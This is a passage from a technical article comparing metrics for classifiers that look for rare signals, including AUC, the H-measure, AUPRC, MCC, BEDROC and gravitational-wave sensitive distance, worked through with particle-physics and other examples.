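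The main table of the same study compares sixteen detector set-ups by AUC and by background rejection at a TPR of 80%. The two rankings agree almost perfectly, and the Mahalanobis distance is second in both. This agreement is to be expected, because both measures depend on loose thresholds. Brand and colleagues call the rejection figure search-oriented, but at a TPR of 80% even the best detector lets through 18% of the background.

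In this case AUC was a good rough guide with one bad failure. This is one data set, and such failures could be more or less common elsewhere. Someone choosing a detector for a real search would still want to check beyond the AUC, because it did not distinguish the failing detector from others with similar scores.

### Hand's objection about costs

Hand raised a deeper objection, which would apply even if the curves never crossed. It concerns how bad a missed signal event is compared with a false positive. Suppose missing one signal event is as bad as r false positives, and there are 10,000 background events for every signal event. The total harm from both kinds of error is then lowest at the threshold where the likelihood ratio of the score equals 10,000/r. If the threshold were set at a lower ratio, the harm from the added false positives would outweigh the benefit of the extra signal events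 found.

If r is 100, for example, selecting nothing misses all 100 signal events, which is as bad as 10,000 false positives. A's best threshold has an FPR of about 0.0005 and reduces the total to the equivalent of about 9,500 false positives. B's has an FPR of about 0.0006 and reduces it to about 6,100.

Usually nobody knows r exactly, so it makes sense to average the lowest achievable cost over a range of plausible values. Hand showed that AUC amounts to an average of this kind. Each threshold is the best one for some value of r. If thresholds are weighted by how many events have scores there, counting signal and background together, the average lowest cost is

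$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}),$$

where π is the prevalence and costs are on a scale where a missed signal and a false positive add up to 1. Ranking classifiers by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average.

The weights, however, come from the classifier's own scores. Two classifiers generally have different score distributions, so AUC averages over different values of r for each. For A, 46% of the weight falls on values of r above 90,000, compared with none for B. (Hand's method replaces a slight dent at the loose end of B's curve with a straight line, but the comparison holds either way.) Hand calls this incoherent because the harm done by a missed signal depends on the problem, not on the software used to look for it. It is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters, then comparing the numbers.

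For rare signals, the size of these values of r troubles me more than the mismatch between them. Only about 0.05% of the weight for A, and 0.06% for B, falls on values of r below 100. Nearly all the weight falls on the preferences of people who would accept hundreds or thousands of false positives to avoid missing one signal event.

### The H-measure

Hand's remedy, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance and uses them for every classifier. Let c be the cost of a missed signal event as a fraction of the two costs added together, so that c is 0.5 when they are equal. The default weight is 6c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. If L is the average lowest cost under these weights, and $L_{\max}$ is the same average for a classifier that cannot separate the classes at all, then

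$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

H is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. Unlike AUC, it depends on prevalence.

Hand used data on bank customers to give an example in which the two measures disagree. A model based on age, dependents and phone ownership had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A model based on home value and debts had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Both models are weak and the difference in H is tiny, so the example shows little more than that the measures can disagree.

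The disagreement is large for A and B. With the default weights, H is about 0.21 for B and less than 0.001 for A. But those weights center on equal costs for the two kinds of error, which is too strict for most searches, since a physicist will accept many background events for each signal event. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes asymmetric default weights for unbalanced problems and recommends that researchers report H with weights based on their own beliefs about the costs. Researchers still have to choose an assumption about costs, but the H-measure makes it explicit.

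### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that Hand's result depends on the assumption that users always pick the best threshold for the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. Real users may not know how to do this, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best on new data.

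Flach and colleagues instead drew the threshold at random, by picking any event in the data and using its score. They drew the cost fraction c separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected cost, on a scale where a missed signal and a false positive add up to 2, is then

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}.$$

This also falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier. They also pointed out that nobody disputes AUC's meaning as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. They showed that the H-measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that its default weights are no less arbitrary than uniform ones.

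The mathematics is right, so AUC has a consistent interpretation as an average cost, and Hand's objection that AUC is incoherent holds only for users who choose their thresholds well. But the reply is a weak defense of AUC in a rare-event search. In the data for A and B, using the score of a randomly chosen event as the threshold would select more than half of all events about half the time, and would give an FPR below 0.001 about once in a thousand tries. The expected cost is about 0.4999 for both classifiers, nearly all of it due to badly chosen thresholds, and the two costs differ by only 0.000002.

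Hand and Flach disagree about what users do with a classifier, but in both accounts AUC gives more weight to thresholds in score ranges that contain more events. When signal is rare, almost all events are background that no sensible search would select.

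## Do precision-recall curves solve the problem?

Precision is the share of a classifier's selections that are signal, which is what anyone who has to follow up those selections wants to know. It cannot be worked out from AUC, because AUC does not change with prevalence. The curve of precision against recall (another name for TPR) is the most popular alternative to the ROC curve. It separates A and B far better than AUC does, but it has its own problems.

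The earlier formula for precision follows from counting. Among N events, πN are signal and (1 − π)N are background. A threshold selects πN × TPR of the first and (1 − π)N × FPR of the second. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of both, and N cancels. This is Bayes' rule for the chance that an event is signal, given that the classifier selected it. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

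$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

So a selection multiplies the odds of signal by TPR/FPR. In the data for A and B, the odds start at 1 to 10,000, so half the selection is signal only if the TPR is 10,000 times the FPR. Neither classifier reaches that ratio at an FPR of 0.0001, but both look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of signal and background events.

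| Classifier, at FPR 0.0001 | TPR | Precision with 100 signal events in a million background | Precision with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3% | 4.1% | 99.77% |
| B | 36.0% | 26.4% | 99.97% |

The same formula converts a precision measured at one prevalence to another. If π is the prevalence in the test set and π′ the prevalence in the real data,

$$\text{odds}' = \text{odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

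A's precision of 99.77% corresponds to odds of about 430 to 1. In real data with 10,000 background events per signal event, the odds are 10,000 times lower, or 0.043 to 1, which is a precision of 4.1%. B's odds of about 3,600 to 1 become 0.36 to 1, a precision of 26%.

The correction assumes that the background in the test set resembles the real background. It also needs enough background events to measure the FPR. In a balanced test set with 10,000 events of each class, one background event would pass this threshold on average, and there is a 37% chance that none would. If none did, the measured precision would be 100%, and correcting for prevalence would not change it.

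### The curve and its area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, with one point for each threshold. A perfect classifier's curve runs along the top of the plot, and a random classifier's is a flat line where precision equals the prevalence. AUPRC is the area under the curve, so random scores get an AUPRC of about 0.5 on a balanced test set and about 0.0001 on the data for A and B.

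The usual way to compute the area is average precision. The grader goes down the ranked list, notes the precision each time a signal event appears, and averages these values over all the signal events. In the eight-event example, the signal events are at ranks 1, 3 and 6:

$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{3}{6}\right) = 0.722.$$

With a thousand copies of every background event, the AUC would stay at 0.733, but the average precision would fall to 0.334. Nearly all of that 0.334 comes from the signal event at the top of the list.

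The score distributions give an AUPRC of about 0.009 for A and 0.32 for B. This puts B ahead by a factor of 35, whereas AUC put A slightly ahead. About 96% of B's AUPRC comes from thresholds with an FPR below 0.0003, a region that can contribute at most 0.0003 to an AUC. AUPRC would be noisier on a real test set with 100 signal events, because a single signal event ranked first adds 0.01 to the average precision, more than A's entire AUPRC.

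### The case for precision-recall

ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that on a fixed data set each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, as long as recall is above zero. They also proved that one classifier's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in the ROC plot if and only if it does so in the precision-recall plot. Two classifiers with equal recall have found the same number of signal events, so the one with the lower FPR has selected fewer background events and has higher precision.

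AUC and AUPRC can therefore give different rankings only when the curves cross. The curves for A and B cross at a recall of 84% in both plots. Precision at that point is about 0.05%, and A's advantage beyond it is too small to see in the precision-recall plot.

Davis and Goadrich gave an example in which the classifier with the lower AUC had a much higher AUPRC. On a data set with 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples, the first classifier had an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second had an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first had the higher AUPRC because it ranked over half the positives very highly.

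They also warned against joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Between two thresholds, the count of false positives grows linearly with the count of true positives, so precision follows a curve that lies below the straight line. In an extreme case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only measured point between the ends of the curve had a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve at 100% recall gives an AUPRC of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031. Average precision avoids this problem because it doesn't interpolate between points.

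In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Each classifier's ROC curve looked the same in both data sets. But at a threshold where one classifier found 500 positives, it also selected 160 negatives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so its precision fell from 76% to 24%. Two classifiers had the same AUC of 0.8, but the one that placed many more positives near the top of its list had the higher AUPRC in both data sets.

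They then retested four programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. As a baseline, they added RNAfold, a general program that predicts how an RNA molecule folds. The first test set had 819 real genes and 11,060 negatives made by shuffling real sequences. The second had 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates from a worm genome.

| Program | AUC, first set | AUC, second set | AUPRC, first set | AUPRC, second set |
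|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |

On the worm data, RNAmicro clearly has the best AUC, but MiRFinder has twice its AUPRC. MiRFinder can find a quarter of the genes at a precision of about 25%, or roughly 28 genes among 110 candidates. A biologist with a limited budget for laboratory tests would choose MiRFinder. The sharp drop in AUPRC between the two sets is weaker evidence, because the negatives in the second set were also harder to tell from real genes. AUC also fell for four of the five programs.

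Much of Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is about how people read plots. An FPR of 0.16 looks small on an ROC curve, and readers may not multiply it by the number of negatives. That is a good reason to show a precision-recall curve, but it doesn't establish that we should use the area under it to judge which model is better.

### Which mistakes count?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it often should not. Their target is the widespread claim that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They begin by writing both areas as averages over the signal events. If the threshold is set at the score of a random signal event, and F is the fraction of all events above it, then

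$$\text{AUC} = 1-\mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{F}\right].$$

Apart from the constant 1 − π, the only difference is the division by F. F is tiny near the top of the list, so a given FPR lowers the AUPRC much more there than further down.

To see what this means for choosing models, McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a background event ranked immediately above a signal event. Fixing a mistake means swapping the two. Every fix raises the AUC by the same amount, 1 divided by the number of signal-background pairs. The gain in average precision depends on where the mistake is. If the swap moves the k-th signal event up to rank r, and there are $n_1$ signal events in all, the gain is

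$$\frac{k}{n_1\,r(r+1)}.$$

The eight-event example has two such mistakes, at ranks 2–3 and 5–6. Fixing either one adds 0.067 to the AUC. Fixing the upper one adds 0.111 to the average precision, and fixing the lower one adds only 0.033.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that fixing a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more. This is usually true, but it can fail when precision rises further down the list. Suppose a list starts with ten background events, followed by nine signal events, one background event and one signal event. Fixing the lower mistake raises the average precision more than twice as much as fixing the upper one. In most rare-event rankings, precision decreases down the list and the rule holds.

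They conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, and not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUC in three situations:

- when nobody yet knows how people will use the model
- when missing a positive is very costly, as in early cancer screening, because the important mistakes are then among low scores
- when people must share out a scarce resource fairly between groups.

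They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is picking molecules for costly laboratory tests.

### The warning about subgroups

The fairness concern comes from another of their theorems. Suppose the data contain two groups, positives are much rarer in one of them, and the model's probabilities are accurate for that group. As positives in that group become rarer, the single fix that would raise AUPRC most becomes almost certain to lie entirely within the other group. A developer who keeps choosing the model with the highest AUPRC could therefore keep improving it for the group with more positives and neglect the other.

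McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they fixed the ranking mistake whose correction raised the score most, and repeated this 50 times. In a more realistic version, they repeatedly tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the highest score. When they used AUPRC as the score, the 5% group improved much more, and under reshuffling the 1% group's AUC fell. When they used AUC, both groups improved together. The reshuffling test used only 100 examples per group, so the 1% group had about one positive.

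The results on real data were milder. The team trained boosted decision trees on four standard data sets, including records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar shares of positives, the results were mixed. Where the shares differed more, an advantage for the group with more positives was more strongly associated with a high AUPRC than with a high AUC. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the gap between the groups' shares of positives.

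They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall *curves* for very unbalanced data but did not say that the area under them should replace AUC.

Little of this counts against AUPRC in a rare-event search. Physicists don't need to treat different kinds of collision fairly, and they know in advance they will need a strict threshold, so they have good reason to care more about mistakes at the top of the list. Searching for particles is more like picking molecules for testing than like cancer screening. But the subgroup effect could still matter if a test set mixed several hypothetical particles in unequal numbers. The model with the highest AUPRC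 might then be the best at finding the most common particle, which is only the most common because of how someone built the test set.

### Five metrics on fraud, proteins and ozone

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, compared AUC and AUPRC with three other metrics. One was Hand's H-measure with its default weights. The other two describe a single threshold. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Li also tested, is

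$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

When almost every event is a true negative, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall. The F-score also combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

The Fβ score weights precision and recall equally when β = 1. The F2 score sets β = 2, which gives more weight to recall. At an FPR of 0.0001, A scores about 0.04 on both MCC and F2, while B scores 0.31 on MCC and 0.34 on F2.

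The test covered credit-card fraud (492 positives among 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%), the location of proteins in yeast cells (20 of 1,484, or 1.35%) and days with high ozone (57 of 1,848, or about 3%). Imani and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each data set, once on the original training data and once with each of four methods that add synthetic positives, which made 20 models per data set. They computed Kendall's τ for each pair of metrics. It is 1 if the metrics rank the models identically, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

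| Pair of metrics | Fraud | Proteins | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and AUPRC | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AUC and MCC | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| AUPRC and MCC | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| AUPRC and H-measure | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| MCC and F2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

AUC agreed poorly with all the other metrics. Imani and colleagues recommend MCC and F2 as the main metrics for very rare positives, with AUPRC and the H-measure as supplements. Their most striking example is logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the fraud data.

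| Model | AUC | AUPRC | H | MCC | Frauds found, of 148 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original data | 0.953 | 0.708 | 0.574 | 0.731 | 92 | 15 |
| With synthetic positives (SMOTE) | 0.968 | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.227 | 130 | 2,019 |
| With synthetic positives (ADASYN) | 0.968 | 0.711 | 0.638 | 0.126 | 132 | 6,595 |
| Random forest, original data | 0.934 | 0.821 | 0.761 | 0.855 | 113 | 5 |

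False positives rose from 15 to 6,595 while the AUC went up slightly. The AUPRC also barely changed, and the H-measure rose, probably because the ranking of transactions hardly changed. Imani and colleagues held the threshold fixed, and a model trained on many synthetic frauds gives every transaction a higher fraud probability, which pushes far more of them over the threshold. A bank could remove most of the extra false positives by raising the threshold. The problem that MCC and F2 detected was real, but it came from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad classifier.

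The random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, is better evidence against AUC. It has the lowest AUC of the four models in the table but clearly the highest AUPRC. At its threshold, it found more frauds than plain logistic regression did, with a third as many false positives.

The correlations deserve caution. The protein test set had only six positives and the ozone set 17, so one or two examples can change the models' ranking. MCC and F2 are calculated from the same four counts at the same threshold, so their agreement is unsurprising, and agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) had argued the opposite, that AUC is robust to imbalance while AUPRC penalizes good classifiers too heavily. Even in the fraud data, one example in 580 is positive, which is far more common than one in a million. *An Imbalance-Robust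 Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports that MCC and the F1 score become unstable when events are extremely rare.

### Prevalence and discovery

AUPRC depends on the test set as well as the classifier, so changing the test set can reverse which of two classifiers scores higher. In the previous section's example, the first classifier ranked 1,000 of a million background events above all 100 signal events, and the second ranked half the signal events at the top and everything else at random. On the full data, the first has an AUPRC of about 0.05 and the second about 0.50. On a balanced sample, with only 100 background events drawn at random, the first scores about 0.99 and the second about 0.82. Someone choosing by the balanced sample would therefore pick the first classifier, even though its top 1,000 events in the full data are all background.

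A grader can avoid this by weighting the background events to match the real prevalence before computing the curve. But for a hypothetical particle, nobody knows the real prevalence, so the grader has to assume one, and which answer scores best may depend on that assumption.

AUPRC also doesn't show whether an excess would count as a discovery. At an FPR of 0.0001, B selects 36 signal events and 100 background events. The background count would typically vary by about 10, so the excess is 3.6 standard deviations, short of the five usually required for a discovery. With a hundred times as much data, the precision would still be 26%, but the excess would be 36 standard deviations. At an FPR of 0.001, B's precision is below 5%, but with that much data the excess would still be 15 standard deviations, although thresholds that loose contribute almost nothing to B's AUPRC.

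## How can performance at very low false-positive rates be measured?

The most direct way to measure a classifier at a strict threshold is to fix either the FPR or the TPR and report the other. To find the TPR at an FPR of 0.001, a grader sets the threshold so that one background event in a thousand passes, then calculates the fraction of signal events that pass. To find the background rejection at a TPR of 50%, the grader sets the threshold at the median signal score and takes the reciprocal of the FPR at that threshold.

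At an FPR of 0.001, A has a TPR of 14% and B has 48%. Fixing the TPR instead gives these figures:

| Fixed TPR | Background rejection of A | Background rejection of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 44 | 741 |
| 30% | 173 | about 39,000 |

At a TPR of 80%, the two look almost equally good, but at 30%, B rejects background more than 200 times better. A fixed-rate measure is therefore useful only if its rate is close to the one the search will use.

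The application usually determines which rate to fix. An LHC experiment's trigger, the system that decides in real time which collisions to record, can pass only a limited number of events per second, and nearly all of them are background. Valassi describes the trigger's goal as the highest TPR at a given event rate. Medical screening also needs a very low FPR, because most of the people screened are healthy. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) describes a way to train a test for the highest TPR at a chosen FPR.

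Fixing the TPR makes more sense for the first filter in a chain, because later steps cannot recover a signal that it discards. *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (Tenorio, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to find faint, steady ripples in spacetime from spinning neutron stars. The organizers ranked 936 teams by AUC, which they considered the most suitable metric the contest platform offered. To judge the entries' practical usefulness, they instead fixed the share of missed signals at 2%. At that setting, the best entries could reduce the computation needed for a search by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

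On an ordinary ROC plot, FPRs below 0.001 occupy the leftmost thousandth of the width. A logarithmic FPR axis gives every factor of ten the same width. If the axis runs from 0.0001 to 1, B's curve is above A's across the left four-fifths of the plot and below it across the right fifth. A logarithmic axis can't reach zero, so a sensible place to start it is the lowest FPR that the test set can measure.

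### The Dark Machines challenge

Particle physicists tried measures at fixed false-positive rates in a challenge run by Dark Machines, a research collective. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 machine-learning methods in more than 1,000 variants. Each variant learned from simulated background alone and then scored how unusual new events looked. The organizers tested the variants on 34 combinations of a hypothetical signal and a "channel", a preliminary selection such as events with at least three electrons or muons.

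They reported AUC, but added the TPR at FPRs of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, because AUC depends mostly on loose selections.

The methods with the best AUCs were often not the best at a fixed FPR. A normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable each event is under the background, had the highest AUC more often than any other method. Aarrestad and colleagues also ranked each method by its result on the signal it handled worst. The methods that ranked highest this way at an FPR of 0.01 had unimpressive AUCs. Some methods did well at very strict thresholds and poorly at moderate ones, so a single fixed FPR would also have missed some differences between methods.

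Only one method had a TPR above zero for every signal at an FPR of 0.001, and none did at 0.0001. These counts understate the methods' performance, because a method failed if it missed a signal in any one channel, even if it found the same signal easily in another. The hardest channel also had only 20,000 background events, so at most two of them could pass at an FPR of 0.0001.

### Partial and weighted areas

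Some measures keep the idea of an area but restrict it to strict thresholds. The partial AUC, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) attributes to a 1989 paper by McClish, is the area under one stretch of the ROC curve. For FPRs from 0 to ε,

$$\text{pAUC}(\varepsilon) = \int_0^{\varepsilon}\text{TPR}\;d(\text{FPR}).$$

A perfect classifier gets ε and a random one gets ε²/2, so the raw number is hard to interpret. Dividing it by ε gives the average TPR over the range. For FPRs below 0.001, this is 0.09 for A and 0.43 for B. McClish's correction instead rescales the area so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1:

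$$\text{pAUC}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUC}(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon^2/2}{\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2}\right).$$

In an example from *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026), the area below an FPR of 0.1 is 0.0137, compared with 0.005 for random scores and 0.1 for a perfect classifier. The corrected value is 0.546. The correction rescales partial AUCs to resemble ordinary AUCs, but when the FPR cutoff ε is tiny, the corrected value is about (1 + average TPR)/2, so the gap between any two classifiers is about half their gap in average TPR.

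Partial AUC still gives equal weight to every FPR within its range. If a search needs an FPR of 0.0001, nine-tenths of the range from 0 to 0.001 is too high to be relevant, so partial AUC over that range has the same problem as full AUC, though on a smaller scale.

The 2015 LHCb contest divided the ROC plot by TPR instead. Its organizers cut the area into five horizontal bands, each covering 20 percentage points of TPR, and gave them weights of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 from the bottom up:

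$$\text{weighted AUC} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\int_{\text{band } j}(1-\text{FPR})\;d(\text{TPR}).$$

The thresholds needed to catch the last fifth of the signal therefore did not count. By this measure B beats A, 0.996 to 0.986, so the weighting corrects the order. But the gap is small because the formula uses 1 − FPR. Reducing the FPR from 0.001 to 0.00001 removes 99% of the false positives, yet raises 1 − FPR by only 0.00099.

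A logarithmic weighting rewards such improvements. The log-weighted AUC is the average TPR along a logarithmic FPR axis:

$$\text{wAUC} = \frac{1}{\ln(\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)}\int_{\varepsilon_1}^{\varepsilon_2}\text{TPR}\;\frac{d(\text{FPR})}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Cañas and Kerekes (2026), in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, used log-weighted AUC to study how well cameras that record many wavelengths detect objects smaller than a pixel. They simulated 28,000 combinations of target, scenery, haze and sensor, and needed a single number for each. They considered AUC too insensitive at FPRs below about 0.001, while the TPR at one fixed FPR would ignore all other thresholds. In their illustration, three ROC curves with AUCs between 0.9 and 1.0 had log-weighted AUCs between 0.27 and 0.90.

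For A and B, with FPRs from 0.0001 to 1, the log-weighted AUCs are 0.45 and 0.65. Random scores would get 0.11. The result depends heavily on the lower limit, because each extra factor of ten adds another stretch where the TPR is low:

| Lowest FPR included | wAUC of A | wAUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.000001 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

A log-weighted AUC therefore means little unless its range of false-positive rates is stated. The lower limit should also be high enough for the test set to measure, or a few background events will determine much of the score.

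### Drug screening and the top of the list

Chemists who screen molecules by computer have a similar problem. A program may rank a million compounds by how likely they are to bind to a protein, but a laboratory can test only the first few hundred or thousand. They usually report the enrichment factor, which compares the share of active compounds found in the top of the list with the share that random picking would find. If the top fraction χ of the list contains $n_\chi$ of the n active compounds,

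$$\text{EF}_\chi = \frac{n_\chi/n}{\chi}.$$

The enrichment factor equals precision divided by prevalence. In the top 0.1% of their lists, about 1,000 events, A has 14 of the 100 signal events and B has 48. Their enrichment factors are about 137 and 479, out of a possible 1,000.

The enrichment factor has two weaknesses. It ignores the order within the top fraction, so a list with its active compounds at ranks 1 to 10 scores the same as one with them at ranks 991 to 1,000. Its maximum also depends on the share of test compounds that are active. If 2% are active, the enrichment factor cannot exceed 50, because precision cannot exceed 100%.

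Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, proposed a measure called BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC). In one of their examples, a list with half the active compounds at the very top and half at the very bottom has an AUC of 0.5, the same as a list with all of them in the middle.

BEDROC gives each active compound a weight that falls exponentially with its rank. If the i-th active compound has rank $r_i$ in a list of N, the average weight is

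$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\alpha r_i/N}, \qquad \text{BEDROC} = \frac{W-W_{\min}}{W_{\max}-W_{\min}}.$$

$W_{\max}$ is the value of W with every active compound at the top, and $W_{\min}$ is the value with all of them at the bottom. The parameter α sets how quickly the weight falls. Truchon and Bayly suggested α = 20, which gives a compound at the top a weight of about 1, one 5% of the way down a weight of 0.37, and one 20% of the way down a weight of 0.02. About 80% of the total weight then lies in the top 8% of the list.

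That is still very loose for a particle search. With α at 20, B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.55. Raising α to 161 puts 80% of the weight on the top 1%, and the scores fall to 0.56 and 0.27. As with the other weighted measures, BEDROC values can be compared only if they were calculated with the same setting.

### Sensitive distance in gravitational-wave searches

Gravitational-wave astronomers use a measure that translates directly into discoveries. Their detectors record continuous noise, in which merging black holes occasionally leave a signal lasting from a fraction of a second to many seconds. In *MLGWSC-1*, Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues (2022) ran a challenge in which six search programs, four based on machine learning, analyzed month-long data sets with simulated signals added.

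They gave two reasons for not using an ROC curve. A continuous stream has no natural number of background events, so the FPR is undefined. The TPR would also depend on how far away the organizers had placed the simulated mergers, and would fall to zero if the mergers were all too distant to detect.

In place of the FPR they used the false-alarm rate, the number of false positives divided by the length of the recording. In place of the TPR they used the volume of space in which the search could find mergers. If simulated mergers are spread evenly through a sphere, this is simply the volume of the sphere times the TPR. The challenge placed lighter black holes closer, so that enough of them would be detectable, and corrected for this with

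$$V = \frac{V_{\max}}{N}\sum_{\text{found}}\left(\frac{M_i}{M_{\max}}\right)^{5/2}.$$

Here N is the number of simulated mergers, $V_{\max}$ is the volume of the largest sphere used, and $M_i$ is the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that largely determines how strong the signal is. The sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere with volume V. For the only data set with real detector noise, the distances in megaparsecs (one is about 3.3 million light-years) were:

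| Search program | 100 false alarms a month | 10 a month | 1 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC (compares data with known signal shapes) | 1,722 | 1,610 | 1,544 |
| Virgo-AUTh (neural network) | 1,609 | 1,400 | 1,092 |
| cWB (looks for matching bursts of power) | 1,407 | 1,332 | 1,229 |
| MFCNN (neural network) | 1,269 | 999 | 650 |
| CNN-Coinc (neural network) | 961 | 621 | 0 |
| TPI FSU Jena (neural network) | 258 | 0 | 0 |

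The ranking of the searches changes with the false-alarm rate. Virgo-AUTh is well ahead of cWB at 100 false alarms a month but behind it at one a month. The lower rate is the relevant one because working searches send out alerts only for candidates with a false-alarm rate of about one a month or less. Comparing distances also understates the gaps between searches. At one false alarm a month, Virgo-AUTh reached 71% as far as PyCBC, so it covered only 35% of the volume and would find about a third as many mergers.

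The last program in the table shows how much strict measures depend on realistic background noise. On simulated noise with the same kinds of signals, it reached 1,488 megaparsecs at one false alarm a month, within 6% of PyCBC. Real noise contains brief glitches that look like signals, and these caused so many high-scoring false alarms that the program found nothing.

Later neural networks did better. *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (2025) notes that AresGW, a successor to Virgo-AUTh, outperformed PyCBC at every false-alarm rate above one a month. At one a month, AresGW reached 1,575 megaparsecs on the same real-noise data, 2% farther than PyCBC, although PyCBC used a standard configuration that was not tuned for the challenge. On the easiest data set, a network described in *Hybrid algorithm combining matched filtering and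 convolutional neural networks* (2025) reached 2,428 megaparsecs at one false alarm a month, compared with 2,492 for PyCBC and 2,363 for the best network in 2022.

*AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends a network called Aframe to merging neutron stars, which are harder for a network because their signals can last minutes. The new version is about as sensitive as the standard searches and needs less computing. An earlier version, built for black holes, had detected 23 candidates in live data, all of which other searches also found.

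### How stable is a measurement at one false alarm a month?

A 2% lead in distance is smaller than the variation between months of noise. *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) tested AresGW on the same simulated mergers in ten month-long samples of real noise.

| False alarms a month | Mergers found, of about 95,700 | Sensitive distance (megaparsecs) |
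|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,167–5,462 | 1,789–1,816 |
| 10 | 3,565–4,361 | 1,593–1,687 |
| 1 | 1,668–3,470 | 1,459–1,575 |

At one false alarm a month, the number of mergers found varied by a factor of two, even though the network and the mergers stayed the same. In a one-month sample, the one or two highest-scoring pieces of noise determine the threshold, and their scores vary greatly by chance from month to month. Distance varied much less, partly because it depends on the cube root of volume. The distance formula also gives little weight to light mergers, and many of the lost mergers may have been light.

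Mislabeled background can have the same effect. The month of noise used in the 2022 challenge still contained about ten real gravitational waves, which astronomers identified only later. If a search detected one of these, the grader counted it as a false alarm. When Koloniari and colleagues removed them, the average number of simulated mergers that AresGW found at one false alarm a month rose from 2,913 to 3,471. Removing them made no significant difference at 10 or 100 false alarms a month.

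### How many test events does it take?

The number of background events that pass a threshold varies by about its own square root. If 25 pass, the standard error is 5, or 20%. Measuring an FPR of f with a relative error of r therefore takes about

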